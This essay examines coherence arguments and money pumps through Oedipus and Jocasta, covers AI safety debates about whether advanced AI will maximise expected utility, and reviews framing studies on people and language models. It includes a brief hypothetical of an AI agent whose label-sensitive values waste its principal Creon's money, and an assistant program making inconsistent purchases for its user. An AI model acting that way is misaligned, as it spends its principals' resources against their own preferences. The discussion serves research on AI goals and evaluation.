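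Working backwards, he sees that he will choose to be single when the trader asks about his mother. Saying no to the first question leads to being single, which is worth 0, while paying leads to marrying Jocasta for 1 coin, which is worth 99. So he pays, although he could have kept the same contract, with the same wording, for free by saying no twice. The trader could charge nearly 100 coins, but 1 is enough. Gustafsson credits Schick with the point that any payment is enough if the agent could have kept the same thing for free.

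The early payment also avoids a problem with reasoning backwards. Some versions of the money pump require agents to trust their own future rationality even after they have chosen irrationally, and it isn't clear why they should. Gustafsson's proof doesn't require this, and it applies to the two questions. Suppose the man could reach the second question without having chosen irrationally. He would still be rational and trust himself to remain so, and he would choose to be single. But then he should have foreseen this and paid at the first question, so saying no was irrational. This contradicts the supposition, so rationality requires him to pay at the first question.

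One might object that paying is sensible, since he can't make his later self say no. Gustafsson agrees about the corresponding payment in his own version. He objects to the structure of the preferences, which prevents the agent from keeping the contract for free. He also keeps the agent's preferences constant, so the agent wants the same things from one moment to the next and should be able to cooperate with itself.

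It's doubtful that this man's preferences are constant. If we count the wedding as one outcome, he ranks it above being single at the first question and below it at the second. On Pettigrew's second account, that is a change of preference, and the man pays to protect himself from it. He is like the man who wants Jocasta but will recoil from her later, and who sensibly pays the trader never to offer him an annulment. If we instead count the wording of the question as part of the outcome, his preferences are constant, but keeping the contract after a question about his mother is a different outcome from keeping it after a question about Jocasta, so he hasn't paid for something he could have had for free.

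The money pump shows that he is irrational only if the wedding counts as one outcome and he has both preferences about it throughout. The first condition is met under Gustafsson's rule for telling outcomes apart, if rationality requires indifference to a question's wording. The second is met on Bermúdez's account, because he insists that Agamemnon and Macbeth have both preferences at once rather than moving from one to the other. So the pump is a stronger argument against these agents as Bermúdez describes them than as Pettigrew does.

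It also assumes that the man must answer each question in the trader's terms. If he can reply to the second question that he is keeping his contract to marry Jocasta, he pays nothing. He also has to foresee the effect of the word "mother" before he feels it, as people can predict at breakfast that they will want cake in the evening. If hearing the plan makes him think of the wedding as marrying his mother, he will refuse to pay at the first question and choose to be single at the second, so the trader will get nothing.

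The trader, however, needs very little control over the wording. Suppose the wording of the second question is left to chance, and it mentions Oedipus's mother with probability r and Jocasta otherwise. If it mentions Jocasta, he keeps the contract for free. Refusing to pay is worth 100 × (1 − r) and paying is worth 99, so he pays whenever r is more than 0.01. He loses his coin because he can't count on choosing the wording himself, even if nobody else is trying to choose it.

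## Judging whether coherence pushes goals towards the things themselves

The man who let a trader choose the words could have protected himself by giving the wedding the same value under every description. This may suggest that coherence pushes an agent's goals away from descriptions and towards the things described. Coherence does bring the values of two descriptions closer together as the agent becomes sure that they refer to the same thing, and we can calculate how close.

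### A limit on how much a description can matter

Suppose Oedipus can sign one of two contracts. The first commits him to marrying Jocasta, and the second to marrying his mother, whoever she is. If Jocasta is his mother, both contracts lead to the same wedding with the same consequences. Suppose too that his choice of contract has no effect on which state he is in. Write A and B for the two acts and s for a state. Then

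EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ Cr(s) × [U(A in s) − U(B in s)].

The states in which Jocasta is his mother add nothing to this sum, because the two utilities there are equal. The other states have a total credence of 1 − Cr(I), where I is the identity. In each of them the two utilities can differ by at most R, the distance between his best and worst outcomes. So

|EU(A) − EU(B)| ≤ (1 − Cr(I)) × R.

For Oedipus, R is 100 − (−1000) = 1100. At a credence of 0.99 that Jocasta is his mother, the two contracts can differ by at most 11 units. His utilities reach the limit exactly at every credence:

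| Credence that Jocasta is his mother | Contract to marry Jocasta | Contract to marry his mother | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89 | −1000 | 1089 |
| 0.50 | −450 | −1000 | 550 |
| 0.99 | −989 | −1000 | 11 |
| 1 | −1000 | −1000 | 0 |

The limit on his ticket prices is a special case, since a ticket that pays 1 or nothing has a range of 1. Utilities have no natural unit, so the 11 is meaningful only as one per cent of the distance between his best and worst outcomes. If an agent's worst outcome is catastrophic, one per cent of that distance may still exceed the value of everything else it cares about.

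The assumption that the acts don't affect the states is necessary. Suppose the states also specify whether Thebes riots, and a riot makes any outcome worse by 500. If a contract that says "my mother" raises the chance of a riot from 0.1 to 0.3, Oedipus should value it at 0.2 × 500 = 100 less than the other contract because of what its words would cause, even if he is certain that both are for the same wedding.

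The derivation also assumes that the two contracts have the same outcome whenever Jocasta is his mother, and the man who cares about the presentation denies this. He is certain that she is, so the formula would allow no difference between his two values for the wedding, but they are 1100 apart. If we let him count the wedding under each description as a separate outcome, the limit on the difference disappears and his preferences can satisfy all four axioms. So the axioms require an agent to treat the two descriptions alike only if we add an individuation principle on which they describe one outcome.

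### Which value wins

Even when the limit applies, certainty only requires the two values to be equal. Oedipus makes them equal by lowering the value of marrying Jocasta to −1000. The man who wants this particular woman instead raises the value of marrying "my mother" to 100. Someone else might settle on −450 for both and be just as coherent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, illustrates the same freedom with pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Someone whose preferences among onions, pineapple and mushrooms run in a circle can lose money, as the scholar in the dean's office did, and so has a reason to change them. But at least six consistent rankings of the toppings would prevent the loss, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

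### Two sons with one dose of medicine

Coherence also doesn't favour a goal about a particular thing over a descriptive goal. Imagine two versions of Oedipus during the plague in the play, each with one dose of medicine. One is devoted to Jocasta and assigns a value of 100 to her getting the dose and 0 to anyone else getting it. The other is devoted in the same way to whoever is his mother. Each can send the dose to Jocasta or give it to the shepherd, who knows who Oedipus's mother is and will take it to her.

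| Credence that Jocasta is his mother | Devoted to Jocasta: send it to her | Devoted to Jocasta: use the shepherd | Devoted to his mother: send it to Jocasta | Devoted to his mother: use the shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

While both men are certain that Jocasta is the mother, they value everything alike, and we could not tell them apart by any offer about the medicine. Then a messenger casts doubt on the story, and their credence that she is the mother falls to 0.30. The first man would now give up as much as 70 units of utility to take the dose back from the shepherd and send it to Jocasta, and the second would give up as much to do the reverse. For each man, 70 units is the difference in expected utility between the two deliveries. Both maximise expected utility, so neither has the kind of preferences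 that a money pump needs.

The man devoted to Jocasta also relies on descriptions, because he has to pick her out somehow, perhaps as the woman lying in the queen's bed. If he suspects that this woman is a servant, he will value "give it to Jocasta" and "give it to the woman in the bed" differently, and the same limit will apply. A goal about a particular thing can make an agent just as eager to check an identity as a descriptive goal does.

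### Something the agent always wants more of

Before we can say that an agent has lost anything, we need something it wants more of, however we describe that thing. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she lost 3 apples for nothing. We can call this a loss without knowing how many apples she thinks an orange is worth, as long as apples have some positive value to her.

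But Yudkowsky adds that "you can prefer some particular apples to other particular apples". If the last five apples came from Alice's favourite tree, and each is worth two of the others to her, she has gained the equivalent of two apples. We would have to look elsewhere for a loss, and she may also have preferences about particular oranges.

The money pumps against the man with the marriage contract all used coins worth one unit each to him. Suppose instead that he valued a coin at 1 when he thought of it as part of Jocasta's dowry and at −1 when he thought of it as part of his mother's. A trader could then collect his coins by mentioning his mother, and the man would be glad to give them up. The trader would get richer, but the man would not be worse off by his own values. If an agent's values for everything depend on the description in this way, no series of trades has to count as a loss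 for that agent.

Most agents presumably want more of some resource, such as money, time or energy, however it is described. We can then measure how much a man values the name on a contract by how much of that resource he gives up for it. Whether he got nothing in return still depends on whether we count contracts that differ only in that name as different outcomes.

Coherence arguments weaken gradually as an agent's preferences draw finer distinctions between outcomes. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who cares only about how many lives he saves. If no other way of spending the budget would save more lives, Robert must behave, roughly, as if he put a consistent price on a life. If he values children's lives more than old people's, we can still criticise him, but only if he could have saved more of one group without saving fewer of the other. If he values each patient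 separately, he has wasted money only if he could have saved everyone he did save and somebody else as well.

### What an AI's outcomes might be

Yudkowsky uses his fruit and pizza examples in an argument about advanced AI. If a machine is intelligent enough, people won't be able to catch it wasting things it wants, so it will seem to us to have consistent preferences. This is one reason AI safety researchers have often modelled such machines as maximising expected utility. As with the story of the dean's office, we have to decide what counts as an outcome before we can apply the argument.

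Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objects in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that the conclusion is empty without such a decision. For any policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every possible history of the world so far, we can define a utility function that awards 1 at each step if the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 if it doesn't. The policy gets 1 at every step, so it maximises this function. Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A".

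That second agent is as sensitive to presentation as an agent can be. It will accept a contract if the choice is between "accept" and "refuse", but turn down the same contract if the choice is between "sign" and "abstain". Shah's construction still makes it an expected-utility maximiser, because histories can include the wording of the question. The same is true of the man who buys and cancels his marriage contract ten times. He does what his policy prescribes after each mention of his mother, so he gets maximum utility every time he pays. If outcomes are whole histories, coherence puts no pressure on an agent to ignore descriptions.

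Shah allows that the axioms are more informative if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment. But he sees no reason to assume that an AI would care only about snapshots, which can't capture everything that matters to us. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, describes an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are whole histories, the agent may like histories that include a round trip. If outcomes are snapshots, it seems to have paid $150 to end up where it started.

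Ngo points out that some sensible goals are about more than one moment, and that a single snapshot may not contain enough information to show whether they have been met. For example, an author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. Many descriptive goals have the same problem. If Oedipus dreads marrying the woman who gave him up on the mountainside, his dread is about her past, and once the witnesses are dead a snapshot of Thebes may hold no trace of it. Snapshots can also fail to show whether goals about particular things have been met. If a snapshot records only what people are like, it will be the same whichever of two perfect doubles is the real Jocasta. So a rule that only snapshots count would not push goals towards the things themselves, and might push them towards features that anyone could have.

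The other difficulty is that nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. Ngo's traveller comes back older and with new memories. People usually ignore such details, but an agent could care enormously about them, or even about the pattern of static on a television, without violating any coherence axiom. Similarly, after the trader's remark, the man with the marriage contract remembers hearing the word "mother", so he is in a new state. Ngo concludes that the argument has content only if we sort outcomes by the features that people consider important. That would be an individuation principle much like Broome's. Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the post's general argument.

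### Conflict inside the agent

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks Shah's objection proves less than people suppose. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function. But coherence concerns the preferences an agent actually has, and if those conflict, they still conflict when an observer can invent other preferences for the agent. She compares two parked cars. In the first, a couple are sitting happily together. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but only the second is likely to drive off once the couple have settled their argument.

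Her other example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 for morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The program may have wanted that exact sequence of purchases. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, then it is spending an extra dollar a week for nothing, and its preference for money gives it a reason to change. Grace claims that incoherence creates a force for change, which makes some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible.

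Her account suits presentation-sensitive goals well because it distinguishes people who behave alike for different reasons. A man who says he cares only about whom he marries, yet pays whenever a trader changes the words, has an inner conflict and a reason to resolve it. Oedipus has no such conflict before the shepherd speaks, so any pressure on him is to find out more rather than to change his goals. A man who really wants the name "Jocasta" on his contract has no conflict either. Grace agrees about a similar case, a creature that values red balls at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days. It "faces no obvious pressure from within" because it isn't incoherent.

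Pressure on such a creature can come from outside. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, you and the AI together could have done better. Names can cause the same problem. Suppose Creon values any portrait of Jocasta, who is also called Epicaste, at 12 coins. He employs an agent who values a portrait labelled "Jocasta" at 15 and one labelled "Epicaste" at 10. The agent buys the first for 14 and sells an identical portrait with the second label for 11. Creon now has as many portraits as before and 3 fewer coins, so he has a reason to replace or retrain the agent. This pressure comes from Creon's preferences, and there would be none if he cared about the labels himself.

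Suppose a creature is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between 10 and 15 blue balls. Grace guesses that reforming its preferences will more probably lead it to price them at exactly 12 than to acquire an entirely new desire. A man torn between values of 100 and −1000 might likewise settle in between. But this is a prediction about how minds tend to become coherent, and no axiom requires a compromise. A man who reflects on why he recoils from the word "mother" may well decide that his horror was right.

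AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists roughly what must be true before the pressure towards coherence leads an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough from it to care, see the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to change its preferences.

The first condition is hard to meet when preferences depend on presentation, because an agent that doesn't know two names refer to the same thing can't notice that it values that thing in two ways. An agent that uses 1,000 names would have 499,500 pairs to check, and most of the checks would find nothing. The third condition can also fail, because someone who has paid for a series of changes that each seemed an improvement might conclude, like the man with the better contract, that the money was well spent. AI Impacts therefore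 describes the force as real but possibly so weak that it often makes no difference. Grace observes that people are still not coherent about Allais's paradox after hundreds of thousands of years.

### What money pumps take for granted

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that AI safety researchers had been relying on "coherence theorems" that don't exist. Money pumps, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation theorem, do concern losses, but they rest on substantive assumptions. Thornley doubts one of the assumptions behind the money pump for completeness.

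His point applies to a man who learns that Jocasta is his mother and then can't rank the wedding against staying single. He has ten coins and a contract for the wedding. A trader offers to cancel the contract for free, and then to sell him a new one for one coin. He doesn't prefer to refuse either offer, so he may end up with the same wedding and nine coins. He can avoid this if he never chooses anything worse than an option he has already turned down. Having given up the wedding with ten coins, he then refuses the wedding with nine. This policy never requires him to act against a preference, because he doesn't prefer the wedding to being single. Similarly, *Absolutist AI* (2023) notes that agents with incomplete preferences may pursue a strategy that leaves them worse off, but that nobody can show they must.

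*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also finds coherence arguments weaker than researchers have presumed. It cites a rule for choosing over time that Petersen devised in 2023 to protect agents with incomplete preferences. Following Bales, it adds that behaving as an expected-utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits.

For presentation-sensitive goals, this removes part of the pressure towards a single value. The limit of 11 units assumed that Oedipus had a utility for every outcome, so it doesn't apply to someone who can't rank the wedding against being single. But the protective policy works only if the man recognises that the second contract is for the wedding he gave up. If the first contract said "Jocasta" and the second says "Epicaste", the policy won't stop him from paying if he doesn't know that they are the same woman, or if he knows but counts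 the two contracts as different outcomes. So even if completeness is secure, a money pump needs a further substantive assumption about what counts as the same outcome.

### What training rewards

People who find Shah's utility functions far-fetched can point to how developers train AI systems. Reinforcement learning scores a system's behaviour with a numerical reward and makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score depends on later results, a system that gives up resources only to end up where it started will score worse than one that doesn't. Training will tend to remove that behaviour, even if it maximises some odd utility function.

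This is a good reply for travel. For descriptions, the result of training depends on what the score measures. A grader who checks only which patient recovered will penalise a system for paying to change the patient's name. A grader who reads the system's reports and dislikes the phrase "my mother" will reward it for avoiding those words, and training may then make it more sensitive to presentation. *Absolutist AI* makes a related point about systems that obey absolute prohibitions. Coherence arguments assume that the reward depends only on the value of the outcomes, and developers can train a system in ways that don't fit this assumption.

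Developers could also train for coherence directly. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes asking a language model for probabilities or choices in invented problems and penalising it for any violation of the axioms. For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against the model's answers when the bets have a total size of 1. The tester doesn't need to know the right answers, only how the events are logically related, which they know because they invented the events.

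Oedipus priced a ticket on Jocasta being in the palace at 0.80 and one on his mother being there at 0.10. If the tester lists only states in which Jocasta is his mother, the bettor does best by selling him half a ticket on Jocasta and buying half a ticket on his mother from him. This guarantees a profit of 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.35, which is the penalty. If the list includes states in which they are different women, the penalty is zero. A developer who used the first list would therefore train a system to price the two descriptions equally, even if it had no evidence that they referred to the same person. The system could satisfy the tester by setting both prices at 0.80, 0.10 or 0.45.

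Andrews suggests something similar for choices among goods, using a theorem by Sydney Afriat about shoppers with limited budgets. The test is whether some utility function explains all the purchases, given that the shopper always wants more of something. Without that condition, indifference between all goods would explain any purchases, so Afriat's theorem needs a resource that the agent wants more of, as Alice's trades do. The tester also has to decide what counts as a separate good. A shopper who pays extra for the one of two identical portraits that is labelled "Jocasta" fails if the portraits count as one good, but may pass if they count as two. Andrews says that coherence doesn't restrict which objective explains the behaviour, and that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible beliefs and goals.

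Andrews also recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing it for consistency only within that role, because it isn't clear that its answers should agree across roles. This is sensible, but it means the tester decides in advance that some differences in presentation may change the model's answers.

Steven Byrnes's 2025 essay *Foom and doom 2 technical alignment is hard* discusses a different argument, which he calls the internal competition argument. It predicts that if an AI system cares about future outcomes and also about other things, such as how it acts, only its preferences about outcomes will survive when it reflects on its own mind. A reader who replied to the essay thought this came closest to an argument they believed.

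If the argument is right, it counts against preferences that depend only on how someone phrases a question. Oedipus's aversion to marrying his mother isn't one of these, because whether he ends up married to her is a fact about the outcome. Even the wish to have "Jocasta" on a tombstone could be compatible with the argument, since the tombstone will be part of the future world.

No amount of reflection or coherence training would distinguish between the two sons with the medicine. Suppose a developer trains an AI system to deliver medicine, and in every training case Jocasta is the patient's mother and the system knows it. A system devoted to Jocasta and a system devoted to whoever is the mother will make the same deliveries, get the same rewards and pass every test of coherence. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents coherence theorems as one reason to expect agents to maximise utility, but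 treats which utility function they will have as a separate problem. According to the paper, a theory that could predict the utility function from how developers train a system would be an important advance. Until such a theory exists, a developer who wants one kind of devotion has to include cases in which Jocasta is not the mother, and decide which delivery to reward.

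## Testing people and language models with two descriptions of one thing

Anyone testing what a person or an AI system already prefers faces much the same problem as this developer. A subject may respond differently to "Jocasta" and "my mother" because of ignorance, a hint in the wording, chance, or a real preference for one description. A sound test needs five parts, each of which prevents a different mistake.

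| If the test lacks | The tester may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| Two descriptions of the same thing | That the subject values one thing in two ways, when there are two things |
| A check that the subject knows this | That Oedipus minds the words, when he hasn't yet heard the shepherd |
| Wording that carries no extra information | That the subject cares about the words, when it has taken a hint from them |
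| Repeated choices under each description | That a subject that answers at random has a preference |
| A second round after the tester points out the identity | That an oversight is a settled preference |

The clerk who offers a man two contracts and explains that both are for the same wedding carries out most of this test. Psychologists have run parts of it for decades, usually without explaining that the two descriptions are of the same thing. Fisher argues that many apparent effects of wording may therefore not violate the requirement of extensionality. People may not recognise that two descriptions are equivalent, or they may count the things described as different.

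### The disease problem

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read the same outcomes described as deaths.

| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody |
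| Losses | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die |

If 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die, so the two rows seem to describe the same choice. Yet 72 per cent of the first group chose the sure programme, compared with 22 per cent of the second.

Most replications find a smaller effect than the original experiment did. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, gave the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries. The odds of choosing the sure programme were about 3.5 times as high under the gain wording, compared with about 9 times in the original. Most other replications from 2020 also found a clear effect. But Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, rewrote the problem as a decision about relaxing Covid rules and found a gap of only about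 5 percentage points among 1,000 Americans, too small to rule out chance.

Each person in these studies saw only one version, so we can't identify anyone who chose differently under the two wordings, but we can work out the minimum share who would. If 72 per cent of a population would take the sure programme under one wording and 22 per cent under the other, at least 50 per cent would switch. The experimenters didn't tell people about the other wording, but anyone could have worked it out by subtraction. These people are therefore more like Oedipus with his scarred ankles, who has the facts but hasn't connected them, than like Oedipus before the shepherd speaks.

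### Are the two versions really the same?

Some researchers deny that the two sure programmes are equivalent. In ordinary speech, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will, so the first sure programme could save anywhere from 200 to 600 people. If "400 people will die" likewise means at least 400, the second saves no more than 200. Both gambles save 200 on average, so someone who wanted to save as many people as possible would choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second, as most people did. David Mandel found in 2014 that many people read the numbers this way, and that those who took them as exact showed no framing effect. In *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference* (2022), Mandel adds that if the versions aren't equivalent, the difference in choices isn't evidence about whether people are rational.

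The obvious remedy for incomplete wording is to describe the options completely. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that the effect disappeared when Druckman wrote in 2001 that "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". Newer experiments suggest that the effect only shrinks. DeKay and Dou compared 81 variants in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (2024) and attributed part of the effect to incomplete wording. DeKay repeated the work in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (2026) with 1,697 people, of whom 477 chose between completely described options, and still found an effect. Incomplete wording therefore explains some of the 1981 result but probably not all of it.

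### What a choice of words gives away

Two logically equivalent descriptions can still tell a listener different things, because a speaker's choice between them can depend on other facts. For example, people are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can explain the result of a 1989 experiment, in which people gave a research team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie later showed people either a very impressive team or a very unimpressive one and asked them to describe its record to a manager. People mentioned successes more often when describing the impressive team.

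A manager should therefore learn something from the wording. Suppose she thinks a team is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that colleagues mention successes for 80 per cent of strong teams and 40 per cent of weak ones, and failures for the rest. If she hears about 30 successes, her credence that the team is strong should rise to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.67. If she hears about 20 failures, it should fall to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. She has good reason to give more money to the team described by its successes, although the two records are identical.

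A tester can prevent this by flipping a coin to choose the wording and telling the subject so. Random assignment alone isn't enough, because a subject who doesn't know about it may still assume that somebody chose the words for a reason. McKenzie and colleagues don't think such hints have been shown to explain the disease problem. A hint would have to favour one programme over the other, but both get the same wording.

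### Showing one person both versions

Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that people who saw both versions of the disease problem often gave conflicting answers, and were puzzled when they found out. They still wanted to avoid risk when the outcomes were described as lives saved and take risks when they were described as lives lost, but they also wanted to be consistent. Such people would have the inner conflict that Grace thinks pushes agents towards coherence. But McKenzie and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Tversky offered only anecdotes about what people wanted. In 1993, Deborah Frisch asked people who had answered inconsistently whether the two versions should be treated alike, and between 31 and 53 per cent did not agree that they should.

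McKenzie and colleagues also gave people both versions of a slightly modified disease problem. Among those who passed a comprehension question, 71 per cent chose the sure programme under the gain wording and 55 per cent under the loss wording, and about a fifth showed a framing effect in their own answers. The experimenters then showed the versions side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and asked people to rate how reasonable it was to respond differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.3 among people who had shown the effect and 0.1 among the others. Arguments for and against consistency hardly changed these ratings. This is evidence that some people stand by their answers, although someone can call two inconsistent answers reasonable without wanting to give them again.

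Another of their experiments did include a second round. People rated how fatty ground beef was, compared with other beef on the market, when the label said "85% lean" and when it said "15% fat", and 45 per cent gave the two labels different ratings. Once the experimenters explained that the beef was the same, only 15 per cent of participants changed their ratings, so at least 30 per cent continued to rate it in two ways. But the ratings don't show that anyone would rather eat the same beef under a different label, because they express beliefs about how the beef compares with other beef, and a label that mentions fat may be a hint about that.

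In other settings, people do revise their choices when they see a conflict. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed 596 students where their hypothetical retirement investments violated axioms of expected utility and let them choose again. On average, the new choices satisfied almost all of the axioms better. Without this step, the researchers would have recorded many oversights as preferences.

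Kahneman eventually proposed letting people decide for themselves, after considering both versions, whether the difference between them justified different choices. This is close to counting two outcomes as different whenever a person actually prefers one to the other. By this standard, the people who defended their answers to Frisch violated no coherence requirement.

Someone whose answer stays the same in a second round still might not prefer one description to the other. McKenzie and colleagues note that rational people may have incomplete preferences. If someone values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, her values don't settle whether to buy it for $15, and she may choose based on the wording. The tester can find out whether she prefers one description by charging a small fee for it. If she used the wording only to settle a choice that her values left open, she has no reason to pay.

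### How language models respond to rewording

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (November 2026), Chandramouli and Gernand repeated these experiments with language models released in 2024 or 2025: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. They used four problems like the one about the disease, each in both wordings. Every model chose the sure option less often under the loss wording. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

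In some runs, the models could first read up to four cards with more information about the options. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4 in these runs, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. The reductions are hard to interpret because most of the information on the cards counted against the gamble, which could lead a model to choose the sure option under either wording.

Every run was a new conversation, so no model had to reconcile its two answers. The results show that wording changes what these models choose, as it does for people, but not what the models would choose after comparing the two versions.

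Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, studied the advice seven language models gave on high-stakes decisions. Stating the same probability as a gain or as a loss changed the kind of recommendation in 32.4 per cent of cases. The models mostly moved to or from an uncertain answer instead of reversing their advice. Asking the same question repeatedly produced less variation, so the wording had an effect beyond noise. Putting the probabilities into a standard form first substantially reduced this effect.

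Reasoning models may do better, though the evidence is less direct than it looks. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and found that reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were very sensitive to it. But the paper's measure gives a perfect score to a model that reverses its choice between the two versions. This makes sense if the versions are mirror images, such as a chance of winning $100 and a chance of losing $100. These are different outcomes, so someone can treat them differently without valuing one outcome in two ways.

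Some apparent preferences come from habits of answering. *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a 2026 study of when models decide to act, asked models whether using a tool would be wise, then reversed the question in three ways, such as asking whether it would be unwise. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B usually answered "No" to both the original and the reversed question. A tester would conclude that these models were reluctant to use tools after asking only the first question, but eager after asking only the second. Seven other models favored the same decision under all three reversed wordings.

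### Consistent preferences between sentences

Language models' preferences can show some coherence even though the models respond so differently to rewording. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, each described by a short text such as "You receive a pet parrot". They repeatedly asked which of two outcomes a model preferred and fitted a utility to each outcome. More capable models gave more decisive and more consistent answers, and for the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

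The fitted utilities are random quantities, each with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose we added the outcomes "Jocasta gets the medicine" and "Oedipus's mother gets the medicine", and a model that knew they were the same woman had means of 1 and 0 for them, with variances of 0.5. It would choose the first over the second about 84 per cent of the time. The utilities could fit its answers perfectly, and none of its preferences need form a cycle. Transitivity between sentences is therefore compatible with valuing one outcome in two ways, as it is for the man who minds how his marriage is presented.

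Mazeika and colleagues controlled for one aspect of presentation, the order of the options, by asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers. A model that always answered "A" would then choose each outcome half the time and look indifferent. This keeps the effect of order out of the utilities, so one can't tell from the utilities alone how much the order mattered.

In a result closer to Oedipus's situation, they found that more capable models valued "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" at roughly the average value of the individual candidates winning, weighted by how likely each was. Oedipus similarly values marrying Jocasta by averaging over who she might be. This is evidence that models can handle uncertainty about whom a description fits, but it doesn't show what they do once they know.

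Later studies also limit what we can infer from fitted utilities. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) used models to judge what a described person would want, and found that their answers about single items and about pairs of priced offers did not fit one utility function. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between models' measured utilities and their behaviour. A good test should therefore use more than one way of asking and include choices that require the subject to give something up.

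### Whether a model connects two names

A model can also respond differently to two names for the same thing because it hasn't connected them. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a language model learns a fact in one direction but can't retrieve it in the other. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) explains one of their tests, which uses invented celebrities. A model might learn that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", and then be asked who directed it.

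The reversed question has to be answerable from the original fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two terms may not produce a fair question. For example, someone who knows only that "Antigone is a child of Oedipus" can't tell which child "Oedipus's child" refers to, because Oedipus has four.

Researchers have since reduced the problem but not removed it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) tested models on facts about invented married couples and parents with children. After ordinary training, accuracy on the reversed questions was zero. Adding statements to the training data that lead back to the same person, such as that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, raised it to nearly 50 per cent. Diffusion models, which don't have to write from left to right,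 have similar trouble. In *DiffER* (2026), they answered "Who is A's parent?" almost perfectly after training on that wording, but did much worse on "Whose child is A?"

Even a model that answers in both directions may store the fact as two separate entries. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs of this in models whose training had overcome the reversal curse. So a tester who confirms that a model can name Oedipus's mother should also ask for Jocasta's son. The simplest precaution is to state in the prompt that the two descriptions refer to the same thing, then check that the model can use that fact. None of these studies measures a preference, but they show how a model, like Oedipus, might value two descriptions differently because it doesn't know they refer to the same thing.

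### A test of preference when the identity is known

None of the framing studies above, whether on people or language models, isolates a preference between two descriptions that the subject knows refer to the same thing. An experiment could do this with a clinic that has two names, Laurel House and Ferry Clinic. The subject, a person or a language model, decides whether to give ten coins to the clinic or to a library.

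1. The tester explains that both names belong to one clinic and that gifts under either name reach the same account, then checks that the subject can get from each name to the other.
2. A coin toss decides which name appears in each question, and the tester tells the subject this.
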